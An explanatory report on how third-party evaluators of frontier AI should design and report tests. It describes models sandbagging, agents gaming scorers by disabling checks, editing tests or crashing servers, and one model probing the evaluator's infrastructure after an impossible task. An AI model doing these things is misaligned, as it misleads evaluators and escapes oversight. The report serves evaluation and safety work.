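# Third-party evaluation playbooks for frontier AI: what they ask of reports on validity threats and sandbagging

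## What third-party evaluations are and which documents guide them

A third-party evaluation is a test of an AI system by an organisation other than its developer. Most such tests concern frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, and many check for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping with a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Developers run these tests themselves, but an outside test adds a result from people who have less to gain from the system's release.

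Third-party evaluation of frontier AI is a young field, and its practices are still loose. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has observed that many evaluators of AI systems do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. Since 2024, government institutes, developers and researchers have published guidance on how to run and report these evaluations. Only OpenAI called its document a "playbook", but this report uses the term for all of them.

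### Who tests, at what stage, and for whom

*A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes recent work by METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known private evaluators. METR estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a human would need, for an AI system to finish it at a given level of reliability. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, would do badly on purpose when high scores might block its deployment.

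Governments have their own testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025 and has built up its evaluation team since November 2023. Its 2024 essay *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists its priorities as misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), effects on society, autonomous action, and the strength of safeguards. Safeguards are the filters, monitors, refusal training and other protections that developers use to make misuse harder.

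The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give the centre versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. The centre has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial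 intelligence".

Commercial firms also take part. According to the FedScoop article, the company Scale AI developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, in partnership with the American centre and then tested roughly 30 frontier models on it.

The AI Security Institute tests models both before and after release. It regards access before release as a large step forward, and uses later tests to see how systems perform in real use and to set a baseline for new ones. It would prefer to test whenever a model in training outperforms the previous best, a developer adds something significant such as web search, or outsiders discover a new way to draw abilities out of existing models. Time is the main obstacle to testing this often. The institute's lightest tier, made up of automated tests, takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Worrying results in these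 tests lead the institute to run its heaviest tier, in which domain experts probe the model at length and ordinary people may try tasks with its help. This tier can take several weeks.

Developers strongly influence this timing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped found, published a report in August 2025 on how its member firms use outside assessors. According to the report, developers bring in assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and the assessors' work becomes particularly valuable as a model nears a capability threshold. This is a level of ability at which the developer's own safety rules require further protections.

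The Forum also distinguishes three jobs that an outside assessor may do for a developer. The assessor may confirm the developer's own work, for instance by rerunning a test in which the model fell just short of a threshold. It may test the same safety claim by independent methods, which the Forum calls robustness. Or it may supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks. Readers need to know which job the assessor did, because supplying extra staff for an internal test is not an independent check on its conclusion. In another arrangement, called embedded assessment, outsiders work with access to a developer's internal systems, documents and staff.

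Developers use the results of third-party evaluations to fix weaknesses. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits work by the American and British institutes with concrete improvements to the company's systems. Governments use the results to prepare for new risks, and the public can use them to check what companies claim about their own products. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), an article on a Swiss security blog, mentions in connection with NIST's guidance that federal agencies and private firms may also consult test results when they buy AI systems. A good result does not certify that a system is safe. In 2024, the AI Security Institute considered the science too immature for evaluators to give confident assurance of safety, and described an evaluation as a snapshot of capabilities and vulnerabilities.

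### The parts of a test: an agent repairs a program

Suppose an evaluator wants to test how well an AI model repairs software. The model receives the files of a small invoicing program that crashes on any invoice dated 29 February, along with a customer's complaint and an instruction to fix the fault. A script then runs checks the model has not seen and awards a point if the program passes them all.

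A **model** on its own only produces text, such as a request to open a file. The software around it, called the **harness** (some evaluators say "scaffold"), gives the model its instructions, turns its requests into real commands, returns the results, stores notes and tries again after an error. A model that works through a task over many steps in this way is an agent. Earlier evaluations mostly put a question to a chatbot and judged the reply. OpenAI points out that an agent's performance depends on the harness and the working environment as well as on the model. For example, if the harness has no retry function, one failed command may end the task.

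The **budget** limits the turns, attempts, time, money and tokens (the short chunks of text a model reads and writes) that an agent may use. DCOD reports an example from NIST's guidance, a limit of 500,000 weighted tokens for everything an agent reads and writes. Such a cap keeps one system from beating another merely by using more computing power.

**Elicitation** is the work of drawing out what a system can do. For example, an agent asked to fix a problem reported by a customer might fail at first because it reads a long error log and loses track of the complaint. It might then succeed after the evaluator gives it a file for notes, rewords a confusing instruction and raises the setting that controls how long the model reasons before it acts. The AI Security Institute's methods also include extra training on the kind of task being tested and deliberate attempts to get round safeguards. How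 much elicitation to do depends on the purpose of the evaluation. OpenAI uses "maximum elicitation" to mean a search for the strongest credible performance, or the worst failure, within a stated budget. An evaluator interested in everyday usefulness might stop earlier.

Elicitation can also make a score too high. If the evaluator repeatedly adjusts the instructions using the leap-year fault and then reports the result on that same fault, the score partly reflects those adjustments. Evaluators usually address this by adjusting the instructions on one set of tasks and reporting results on another.

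A successful repair earns one point. The **transcript** records everything the model received, wrote and did during the attempt, and may run to hundreds of pages. A reviewer can use it to learn whether the agent corrected the calendar calculation or made the program skip every invoice dated 29 February. The **reasoning trace** records the model's intermediate reasoning before each action. It might contain a remark that the hidden checks probably test leap years, which would change how a reviewer interprets the tidy repair. Developers often withhold these traces from outside users, but METR and Apollo have used them in evaluations of OpenAI's models since GPT-5.

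Organisations use the terms "evaluation" and "assessment" differently. OpenAI uses "evaluation" for a single test and "assessment" for a wider judgement that may also draw on documents and interviews. The Frontier Model Forum uses "assessment" throughout, including for reviews in which nobody runs the model.

### Two kinds of validity

A score of 80 per cent on a hundred such repairs measures performance only on those repairs in that harness. Any broader conclusion requires two further assumptions to be true.

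**Construct validity** means that a test measures what it is meant to measure. The construct is the ability being tested, here skill at repairing software. If all hundred faults concern dates, the test measures only skill at repairing date faults, and if half of the points reward neat formatting, it also measures formatting. The Frontier Model Forum gives examples with higher stakes. Questions about pathogens may measure knowledge of general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon, and game-style hacking exercises may measure puzzle-solving rather than real offensive skill.

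**External validity** means that the result holds outside the test. The invoicing program is small and tidy, with one known fault and a clear complaint. A company's real software may be twenty years old and badly documented, and the person reporting the fault may have misunderstood it. A model that can repair the invoicing program may be unable to repair the company's software, even if the test measured its skill fairly. External validity also depends on which users the evaluator has in mind. When the concern is an inexperienced criminal, the AI Security Institute recommends prompts that reflect a novice's limited knowledge, taken if possible from recorded conversations with real novices.

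The most detailed advice on validity threats and sandbagging is in *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guide recommends that evaluators define, in advance and in workable terms, the construct they intend to measure, state what the definition excludes, and measure the construct's components separately if it has several. For external validity, it recommends test conditions as close to real use as is practical.

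The Network also warns that relying on automatic scoring can weaken construct validity. Automatic scoring is cheap and consistent, so evaluators who rely on it drift towards testing abilities that a machine can score easily. In the invoicing example, a script can check whether the program still crashes, but it is harder to automate a check of whether a colleague could understand and maintain the repair. The Network therefore treats the choice to automate as a design decision, and asks evaluators to compare automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

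### The guidance documents

Six documents matter most for the rest of this report. One of them, STREAM, is a standard that researchers proposed in August 2025 for the reports developers publish on their own models. It is relevant because outside evaluators have to answer many of the same questions in their reports.

| Document | Date | Intended user | Scope | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
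| AI Security Institute, early lessons | 2024 | Evaluators, developers and governments | Choice, timing and design of third-party tests | None; an invitation to discussion |
| Frontier Model Forum, report on third-party assessments | August 2025 | Developers and the assessors they engage | Outside checks on capabilities and protections under developers' safety frameworks | None; describes members' practice |
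| STREAM | August 2025 | Developers | Evaluation results in developers' own model reports | None; a proposal |
| NIST, AI 800-2 | Early 2026 | Technical staff, developers, third-party evaluators | Automated benchmark tests of language models | Voluntary; initial public draft |
| OpenAI, shared playbook | 29 May 2026 | Third-party evaluators, readers of their reports, standards bodies | Tests of capabilities and safeguards in frontier models, including agents | None; recommendations |
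| Network, best practice | July 2026 | Third-party evaluators, including new ones | Automated capability tests that already exist | None; guidance |

The British essay of 2024 is now mainly of historical interest. It states that it does not offer robust recommendations, and separate guidance has since addressed many of the questions it listed as open.

NIST announced its document as an initial public draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, with comments open until 31 March 2026. The draft takes evaluators through defining what to measure, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. It concentrates on capabilities, but *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment letter on a Princeton computer science site, argues that accuracy is necessary but insufficient and that reliability should be a separate objective. The Network built its guide on the draft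 and in July 2026 still linked to the initial version, so the international guidance is based on a text that NIST may still change.

No law obliges an evaluator to follow any of the six. The Frontier Model Forum stated in its report that no prescribed standards for this work existed at the time. The closest thing to a requirement is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers may choose to sign. The Network notes that the Code requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, reproducibility and internal validity (that the result comes from what the evaluator believes produced it, not from a flaw in the test). Voluntary advice may also become more formal over time. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards and established frameworks into specific criteria that third parties can use to check whether a product conforms.

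OpenAI is writing about how others should test its own models, and the Forum's report describes outside evaluation from the point of view of the firms being evaluated. Both have practical knowledge that outsiders lack, such as which harness gets the best performance from a model, but they also have an interest in what counts as a fair test. The government institutes have less of a commercial stake, but they depend on developers for early access.

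### What the two guides for evaluators leave open

The playbook and the Network's guide are the most recent of the six documents and deal most directly with third-party evaluators, but their limits are quite different.

The Network covers only automated tests, mostly of capabilities, that somebody else has already built. It excludes tests of agents (though it considers much of its advice applicable to them), attacks on safeguards, and judgements of professional skill that need an expert. It also excludes propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way rather than what it can do, and the interpretation of results. The invoicing agent would fall outside its main scope, as would the question of what an 80 per cent score means for a company that wants to use the agent.

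Another exclusion is uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with an AI system and with ordinary means such as an internet search. NIST has since addressed these studies in a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which it opened for comment on 24 November 2026. "SI" is the new official term for AI. In August, NIST had released a broader draft on how to design evaluations, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

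OpenAI's playbook covers agents and safeguards, the two largest gaps in the Network's guide. But OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the playbook does not settle how third parties should evaluate misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) or propensity. OpenAI's reason is that a harness that lets a model work for longer may also change the kinds of unintended behaviour it shows, and nobody yet understands this effect well enough to recommend a setup.

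This gap matters for sandbagging, a model's strategic underperformance in an evaluation. Sandbagging is a question of propensity rather than capability, because it concerns whether a model that can repair the invoicing program would botch the repair on purpose if a good score threatened its release. OpenAI wants evaluators to check for sandbagging and cites Apollo's test as an example, but neither guide offers a general method for designing such a test.

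## Which claim an evaluation supports, and how the test setup limits it

An evaluator who reports that an agent repaired 80 of 100 programs still has to explain which claim that result supports. The claim may be that the model can do this kind of work at all, or that it does the work better than a rival. A harness that suits one of these claims may be wrong for the other. OpenAI sorts evaluators' claims into three kinds and matches each with a harness and the evidence a report should contain.

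| Claim | Harness and budget | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability under strong elicitation:** the system can complete tasks of a certain type | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would reasonably use | Harness, tools and elicitation guidance; budget, tokens, cost and time; why the setup is a credible stand-in for the claimed ability |
| **Controlled comparison:** system A outperforms system B | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance | Tasks, tools, scoring, harness and budget; token efficiency or cost; known limitations |
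| **Safeguard robustness:** the protections are sufficient against a given attack | A setup that produces the strongest credible attack by the relevant kind of attacker | The behaviour or attack in question; the safeguards as configured; the elicitation strategy, harness and budget |

A capability claim is about what is possible, so the evaluator should help the model as much as a capable user would. When comparing models, equal conditions matter more than high scores. Evaluators can also compare two systems that each run in their own best harness, but OpenAI wants them to label the result as a comparison of whole systems, since it then includes the harnesses. For coding agents, OpenAI suggests its own open-source Codex CLI as a shared harness, though it may suit OpenAI's models best.

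Safeguard claims are easy to overstate. SecureBio, a non-profit research group, tested GPT-5.5 for biological risks before its release. According to the system card, the technical report OpenAI published with the model, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 consistently recognised high-risk requests and declined to give detailed practical help. This is good evidence about how the model responds to people who ask openly. But SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get round the protections, and said that this remained uncertain. OpenAI reports that in a separate test of the model's cyber safeguards, expert testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) found a general way round them.

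### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules an agent has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for the same model. In the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects, Astra scored 62.7 per cent at a cost of about $26,000. In a second harness, the Provider Adapter, it scored 99.9 per cent for about $19,000. The adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long interaction while keeping the context the model needs.

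The 99.9 per cent figure supports the capability claim that Astra can solve nearly everything in the test with these features switched on. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses the figure in roughly this way when it declares the benchmark saturated.

The same figure does not support a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent, which makes the gap 55 points instead of 92. Sol would have done better with the extra features too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports on Sol with retained reasoning and compaction, and tripling 7.8 per cent would give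 about 23. Astra is clearly the stronger model on these figures, but part of the gap reported in the news came from the harness.

The harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning setting did. TNW notes that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with reasoning set to "none". That is 34 points above its score in the standard harness with reasoning at the maximum.

### Why a score is often only a lower bound

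An agent that fails to repair a program may lack the skill, but it may also have run out of tokens or lost earlier findings because the harness discarded them. A genuine success shows that the model has the skill, so a capability score is a lower bound on what the model can do. To treat the score as an upper bound, the evaluator would have to show that no reasonable change to the harness or budget would raise it.

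Some of the clearest evidence comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent must carry out an attack from start to finish. OpenAI reports that when AISI raised the budget on its ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI does not give the starting score, so the figure could mean 59 percentage points or 59 per cent of the earlier score. In the second case, an agent that used to complete ten steps of an attack would now complete about sixteen.

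AISI's own publications support the direction of this result. One of its ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the range with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no completions and might have concluded that no model could complete the range. Even 100 million tokens may be too few, because AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, and OpenAI's system card reports the same for GPT-5.5.

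The effect also appears on shorter tasks. In AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks, which test single skills, models solved about 8 per cent only after AISI raised the token budget from 10 million to 50 million.

AISI's explanation is that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in line with the time a skilled human would need, a pattern it found across its own cyber tasks and METR's software tasks. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety. AISI has found this pattern only in cyber and software work, and individual tasks vary a lot around it.

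The harness can lower a score in the same way. OpenAI states that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's own cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, and shows the improvement in a chart but gives no figure in the text. The system card is the primary report on those ranges, but its section on them does not compare harnesses. It lists only a pass or a fail for each of 15 scenarios, of which GPT-5.5 passed 14. The size of the gain is therefore hard to check, although the ARC-AGI-3 results make a large gain plausible.

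OpenAI advises that if performance is still improving when the budget runs out, the report should describe the score as a lower-bound estimate or as performance under that harness and budget.

### How much a larger budget adds

The most systematic study so far, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), comes mainly from AISI staff. It tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks, with more tokens than evaluators usually allow. It used one simple harness that summarised earlier work when a run grew long and let the model submit answers repeatedly. The model learned whether each answer was correct in half of the runs and received only an acknowledgement in the rest.

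| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
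| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

The first four columns come from the study, using the upper end of the usual budget where evaluators differ. The last column, calculated from those figures, is the gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets. TerminalBench appears to gain almost nothing from extra tokens because its usual budget was already close to the tested one, and the last column accounts for this. AISI measured from a lower starting point and found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 per cent.

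HealthBench is an exception, at least in this harness, because every model stopped improving on it within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and help little where it gets no feedback. The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because the study used only twelve problems and results varied widely between models.

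McFadyen and colleagues judged whether a model had plateaued by its growth over the last doubling of the budget, which they called weak if it was less than one percentage point per tenfold increase. By this measure, all six models on TerminalBench and all ten on AISI's narrow cyber tasks were still improving at the budget limit. A plateau would not prove that a model can do no better, because the harness may be causing it. The researchers describe their results as a conservative lower bound.

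A report also needs to explain how the evaluator divided the budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs with the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42 to 61 per cent. On FrontierMath the average rose only from 63 to 65 per cent, and three of the newest models did worse, because each short run ended before the model had got far enough.

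*When Agents Slow Down*, published in September 2026, suggests that this advantage of long runs fades as budgets grow. It rates four agent systems on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If an evaluator runs ten independent sessions and keeps the best result, that result beats the result of one further session at odds of ten to one, so running ten times as many independent sessions always adds 400 points. Some systems gained more than this at small budgets by continuing a single session. All four kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but at the largest budgets their pooled gains fell below 400 points per tenfold increase. At those budgets, an evaluator would learn more from a fresh attempt than from a longer one.

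Agents that spend more do not always score better. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares agents on an offensive and a defensive security benchmark. On the defensive one, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest while costing less than some weaker runs. To study budgets without paying for a second test, the paper replays finished runs and counts any that spent more than $0.80 as failures. However, an agent that knew about the limit might have worked differently.

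### What one success costs

A low success rate can still matter if attempts are cheap. OpenAI therefore recommends that reports give the expected cost per successful solve wherever evaluators can measure success across repeated attempts.

Suppose an attempt costs $40 and 3 per cent of attempts succeed. Let *c* be the cost of an attempt, *p* the success rate and *E* the expected total cost of getting one success. The attacker pays *c* for the first attempt. With probability 1 − *p* it fails, and the attacker is back at the start with the same expected cost ahead:

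*E* = *c* + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = *c* / *p*

Here *E* is $40 / 0.03, or about $1,333. Many criminals could afford that for a successful break-in, even though a 3 per cent success rate looks like failure in a results table. The $1,333 is an average, so an unlucky attacker would pay more. There is a 37 per cent chance that the first 33 attempts all fail, and an attacker who wants a 95 per cent chance of success must budget for 99 attempts, or $3,960.

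The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Suppose the 3 per cent is an average over 100 tasks. The model might have a small chance on each task, or it might always solve three and never solve the other 97, in which case retrying those 97 wastes money. McFadyen and colleagues deal with this by reporting separately which tasks a model can solve and how reliably it solves them. Attempts may also not be independent in a real attack, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders. One scenario in the cyber ranges that OpenAI uses temporarily locks out an agent that sets off too many defences at once.

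The formula also assumes the attacker can recognise a success. This is reasonable for a break-in, where the attacker either gets access or does not, but a wrong answer to a hard scientific question may look like a right one. If an expert must check every answer at $200 each, the expected cost becomes ($40 + $200) / 0.03, or $8,000. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, repeated answers on Humanity's Last Exam added 25 points when the model was told whether it was right and only 9 points when it was not. Even the 9-point figure overstates the gain, because the researchers gave credit for any correct answer in the series, including one the model later abandoned.

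A few attempts give only a very rough estimate of the cost per success. The system card records that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, whereas Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's figure as two of ten. The extra success halves the estimated cost. With one success in ten, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 0.3 to 45 per cent. If each attempt cost $40, the cost per success could be anywhere from about $90 to $16,000.

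Scores that combine several attempts can hide the cost entirely. OpenAI counts a scenario in its own cyber ranges as passed if any of 16 trials succeeds. A model with a 10 per cent chance per trial would pass a scenario 81 per cent of the time. This rule suits a claim about what GPT-5.5 can do, but readers need the success rate per trial to judge how dependable or expensive the model is.

The system card includes one result on cost from an outside evaluator, the security company Irregular. On a set of long hacking scenarios, GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 26 per cent, against 9 per cent for GPT-5.4, and the cost per success fell by a factor of 2.7. The success rate rose by a factor of 2.9, so each attempt probably cost about as much as before and the saving came from fewer failures.

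### When a shared setup is the right choice

An evaluator might decline to give every model its best harness in order to compare models. METR, for example, estimates time horizons, or how long a task AI systems can finish, to see how they change from one model to the next. If each new model also got a better harness, METR could not tell how much of the progress came from the model.

OpenAI describes how METR avoids this problem. For each batch of published estimates, METR uses the same tasks, scoring and statistical method, and a small set of reusable harnesses. When it enlarged its task suite and moved to different testing software, it announced the change and retested models under the new setup. Readers could then compare old and new models without wondering whether the software had caused the difference. A shared harness does not prevent models from succeeding through shortcuts, so METR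 must still correct for those successes.

The Network says scoring should always be the same for every model. Whether the prompts and settings used to produce answers should also be the same depends on the evaluation's purpose, because a prompt that works badly with one model shows little about what that model could do.

Evaluators may deliberately use a shared setup that lowers scores. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates time horizons for cyber work, and acknowledges that this understates their abilities. Without the limit, the latest models succeed on so many tasks that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

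But even a fair comparison, with the same token budget for every model, may understate progress if that budget is small. AISI estimates that, for models near the frontier, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifts the time horizon at 80 per cent reliability from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gain more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend over the past year is about 60 per cent steeper at the higher limit.

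McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a wide range. Some developers have started to report results this way. For example, OpenAI's preview system card for GPT-5.6 shows how performance changes with reasoning effort instead of giving a single score.

### Keeping tuning separate from the final test

To keep tuning from inflating the reported score, the Network recommends that evaluators divide the test items into three sets with no overlap. The **exploratory set**, perhaps two to five items, is for trying things by hand and seeing how the model behaves. The **tuning set**, typically 70 to 80 per cent of the items, is for choosing prompts and settings. The **evaluation set**, typically 20 to 30 per cent, is for the final reported score, and evaluators should not look at it until they have finished tuning. The Network calls failing to keep final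 data separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of success on each item, whichever prompt the evaluator uses. The evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 30 final items and reports the best result. Each prompt's score has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. If the scores vary independently between prompts, the best of the 20 will average about 67 per cent. The evaluator may believe that the winning prompt unlocked a hidden ability, but on 30 new items the same prompt would average 50 per cent.

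In practice the prompts are tested on the same items, so their chance errors are correlated and the inflation is usually smaller. Some prompts are also better than others. If the evaluator scores the chosen prompt on a separate final set, the result still includes the real improvement but not the inflation from picking the highest score.

The Network acknowledges that the percentages are only a rule of thumb. The absolute number of tuning items matters more. With 1,000 items, an evaluator could tune on 200 and keep 800 for a precise final score. Small and expensive tests are harder to split. Twelve mathematics problems would leave two or three for the final set, and a cyber range such as The Last Ones is a single, indivisible task. In these cases, it is sensible to tune on other tasks of the same kind, or to use a simple, general harness without adapting it to each benchmark, as McFadyen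 and colleagues did. This may elicit somewhat less of the model's capability, but it makes the score more trustworthy.

OpenAI's playbook urges evaluators to search for the strongest credible performance but, unlike the Network, has no rule about separating tuning items from final ones. Evaluators who follow the playbook should adopt the Network's rule as well. Both documents ask for a record of the elicitation methods, and the Network wants it to include the settings that evaluators tried and discarded. That record lets readers see how many prompts evaluators tried before getting the reported score.

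### Matching the budget to the threat

A natural objection to strong elicitation is that it tests a situation that hardly ever occurs. Few people will use 100 million tokens on one task, build a special harness for it and try again after each failure. A test that does all this may overstate how dangerous or useful a model is in ordinary use.

OpenAI accepts part of this objection and warns that testing with too large a budget can overstate how likely or severe a problem is. It says safeguard testing should match the adversary. If a developer claims that its protections withstand expert misuse, the test should include the strongest credible attack that an expert could mount within a defined budget. A test that uses only simple prompts supports only the claim that the model resists simple prompts. The same reasoning applies to help given during the test. McFadyen and colleagues point out that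 telling a model whether its answer is correct is most realistic where people can already check, as by running code.

An unrealistically generous test can be useful when the model fails it. To check whether GPT-5.5 had reached the most dangerous cyber level in OpenAI's safety framework, OpenAI gave the model large amounts of computing power and automatic checks on its progress. GPT-5.5 did not produce a working exploit of critical severity against the standard configuration of any of the well-protected software it targeted. This failure is more reassuring than one with fewer resources would have been, because most attackers would have less help. If GPT-5.5 had succeeded, OpenAI would have learned little about what an amateur could do with the model.

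The weak point in OpenAI's answer is that nobody knows exactly how much attackers can spend, and that amount changes over time. AISI notes that as token prices fall, many more people can afford token budgets that were once limited to wealthy organisations. A result matched to today's attackers may therefore soon be out of date.

A curve showing performance at many budgets is better than a single score at the budget the evaluator considers realistic. The low end shows what a person with few resources could do, and the high end what a state or a large criminal group could do. Readers who disagree with the evaluator about the threat can look at a different part of the curve.

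The disadvantage is the expense, because high-budget runs use most of the tokens. AISI is trying to predict their results from cheaper runs, and to find the smallest budget at which a model stops solving new tasks. Many outside evaluators have far less money than a government institute, and the Network leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

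## Reward hacking, contamination and broken tasks

An evaluator can choose the right harness and a generous budget and still get a misleading score. An agent credited with 80 out of 100 software repairs may have tricked the scorer on some of them and had the answers to others in its training data. It may also have correctly repaired some of the other 20 programs without getting credit. OpenAI's playbook counts all of these as validity threats, which are problems that keep a score from supporting the claim based on it.

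**Reward hacking** means getting credit through a shortcut in the task or scorer without showing the ability that the test should measure. In the invoicing example, the agent could make the program skip every invoice dated 29 February, which would earn the point if the hidden checks only test for a crash. **Contamination** raises a score because the tasks or answers were in the training data or the agent could find them during the test. If the invoicing program is public and its developers fixed the fault years ago, the model may remember their fix or download it. A **broken task** is unsolvable, ambiguous or wrongly scored. For example, the hidden checks might call a function by a name that isn't in the instructions, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails.

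Reward hacking and contamination raise scores. OpenAI defines broken tasks as a cause of underperformance, but some also raise scores, because an incomplete fix can pass if the checks cover too little. Evaluators cannot rely on these errors to cancel out, since the errors affect models differently. CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* points out that loopholes in effect penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions more closely.

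### How often agents cheated in CAISI's tests

In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI published a study of cheating in the centre's past evaluations of agents. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what the evaluator meant a task to measure and how the evaluator implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. By this definition, a model can cheat without intending to and without breaking a written rule, because a solution the evaluator did not intend still makes the score misleading.

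The study divides cheating into two types. In **solution contamination**, the agent finds information during the test that improperly reveals the answer. In **grader gaming**, it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the intended task. The study did not look for answers that models had memorised in training.

| Benchmark | What agents did | Type | Share of runs that succeeded by cheating |
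|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Looked up newer versions of the code, which contained the fix | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code to pass the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version (known software vulnerabilities) | Crashed the server without using the vulnerability | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

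On CVE-Bench, an agent has to exploit a particular vulnerability to produce some effect on a server, such as making it unresponsive. CAISI found that in one run GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding. The run passed because the scorer checked only the server's state. Several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests that the tasks were largely at fault.

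The low rates on the other benchmarks are averages over several models. CAISI ran at least five models once each on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and all five cases of grader gaming came from OpenAI's o4-mini, so its rate was about 1 per cent, five times the average. The rates are also shares of all runs rather than only successful ones. If a model passed 20 per cent of its CVE-Bench runs, and passed by cheating in 4.8 per cent of all runs, about a quarter of its passes would be false.

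CAISI describes the rates as lower bounds. Human reviewers confirmed every successful case the study reports, which removed false alarms, but the search may have missed others. The runs also came from earlier projects that used different models and numbers of attempts, so the study is a poor basis for ranking models by honesty.

Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. In CAISI's analysis of flag guessing, all 14 models tried to guess the secret answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and some did so in most of their attempts, but none guessed correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, agents sometimes edited the tests, but this did not help because the scorer restores the original tests before grading. The low success rates are therefore partly due to good defences.

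*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AISI, reports that every model checked in the institute's own cyber tests attempted to cheat in some runs. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is a shortcut to the goal that falls outside the task's scope or breaks the rules. This definition depends more than CAISI's on how clearly the evaluator has stated the scope and rules.

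The evidence on whether stronger models cheat more is mixed. CAISI cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who built impossible versions of common benchmarks that models could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. AISI found no clear trend with capability and thinks the details of a model's training matter a great deal.

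Broken tasks may also lead models to cheat. AISI once set up a cyber test incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt triggered a security alert but did no damage.

### Finding hacks in transcripts

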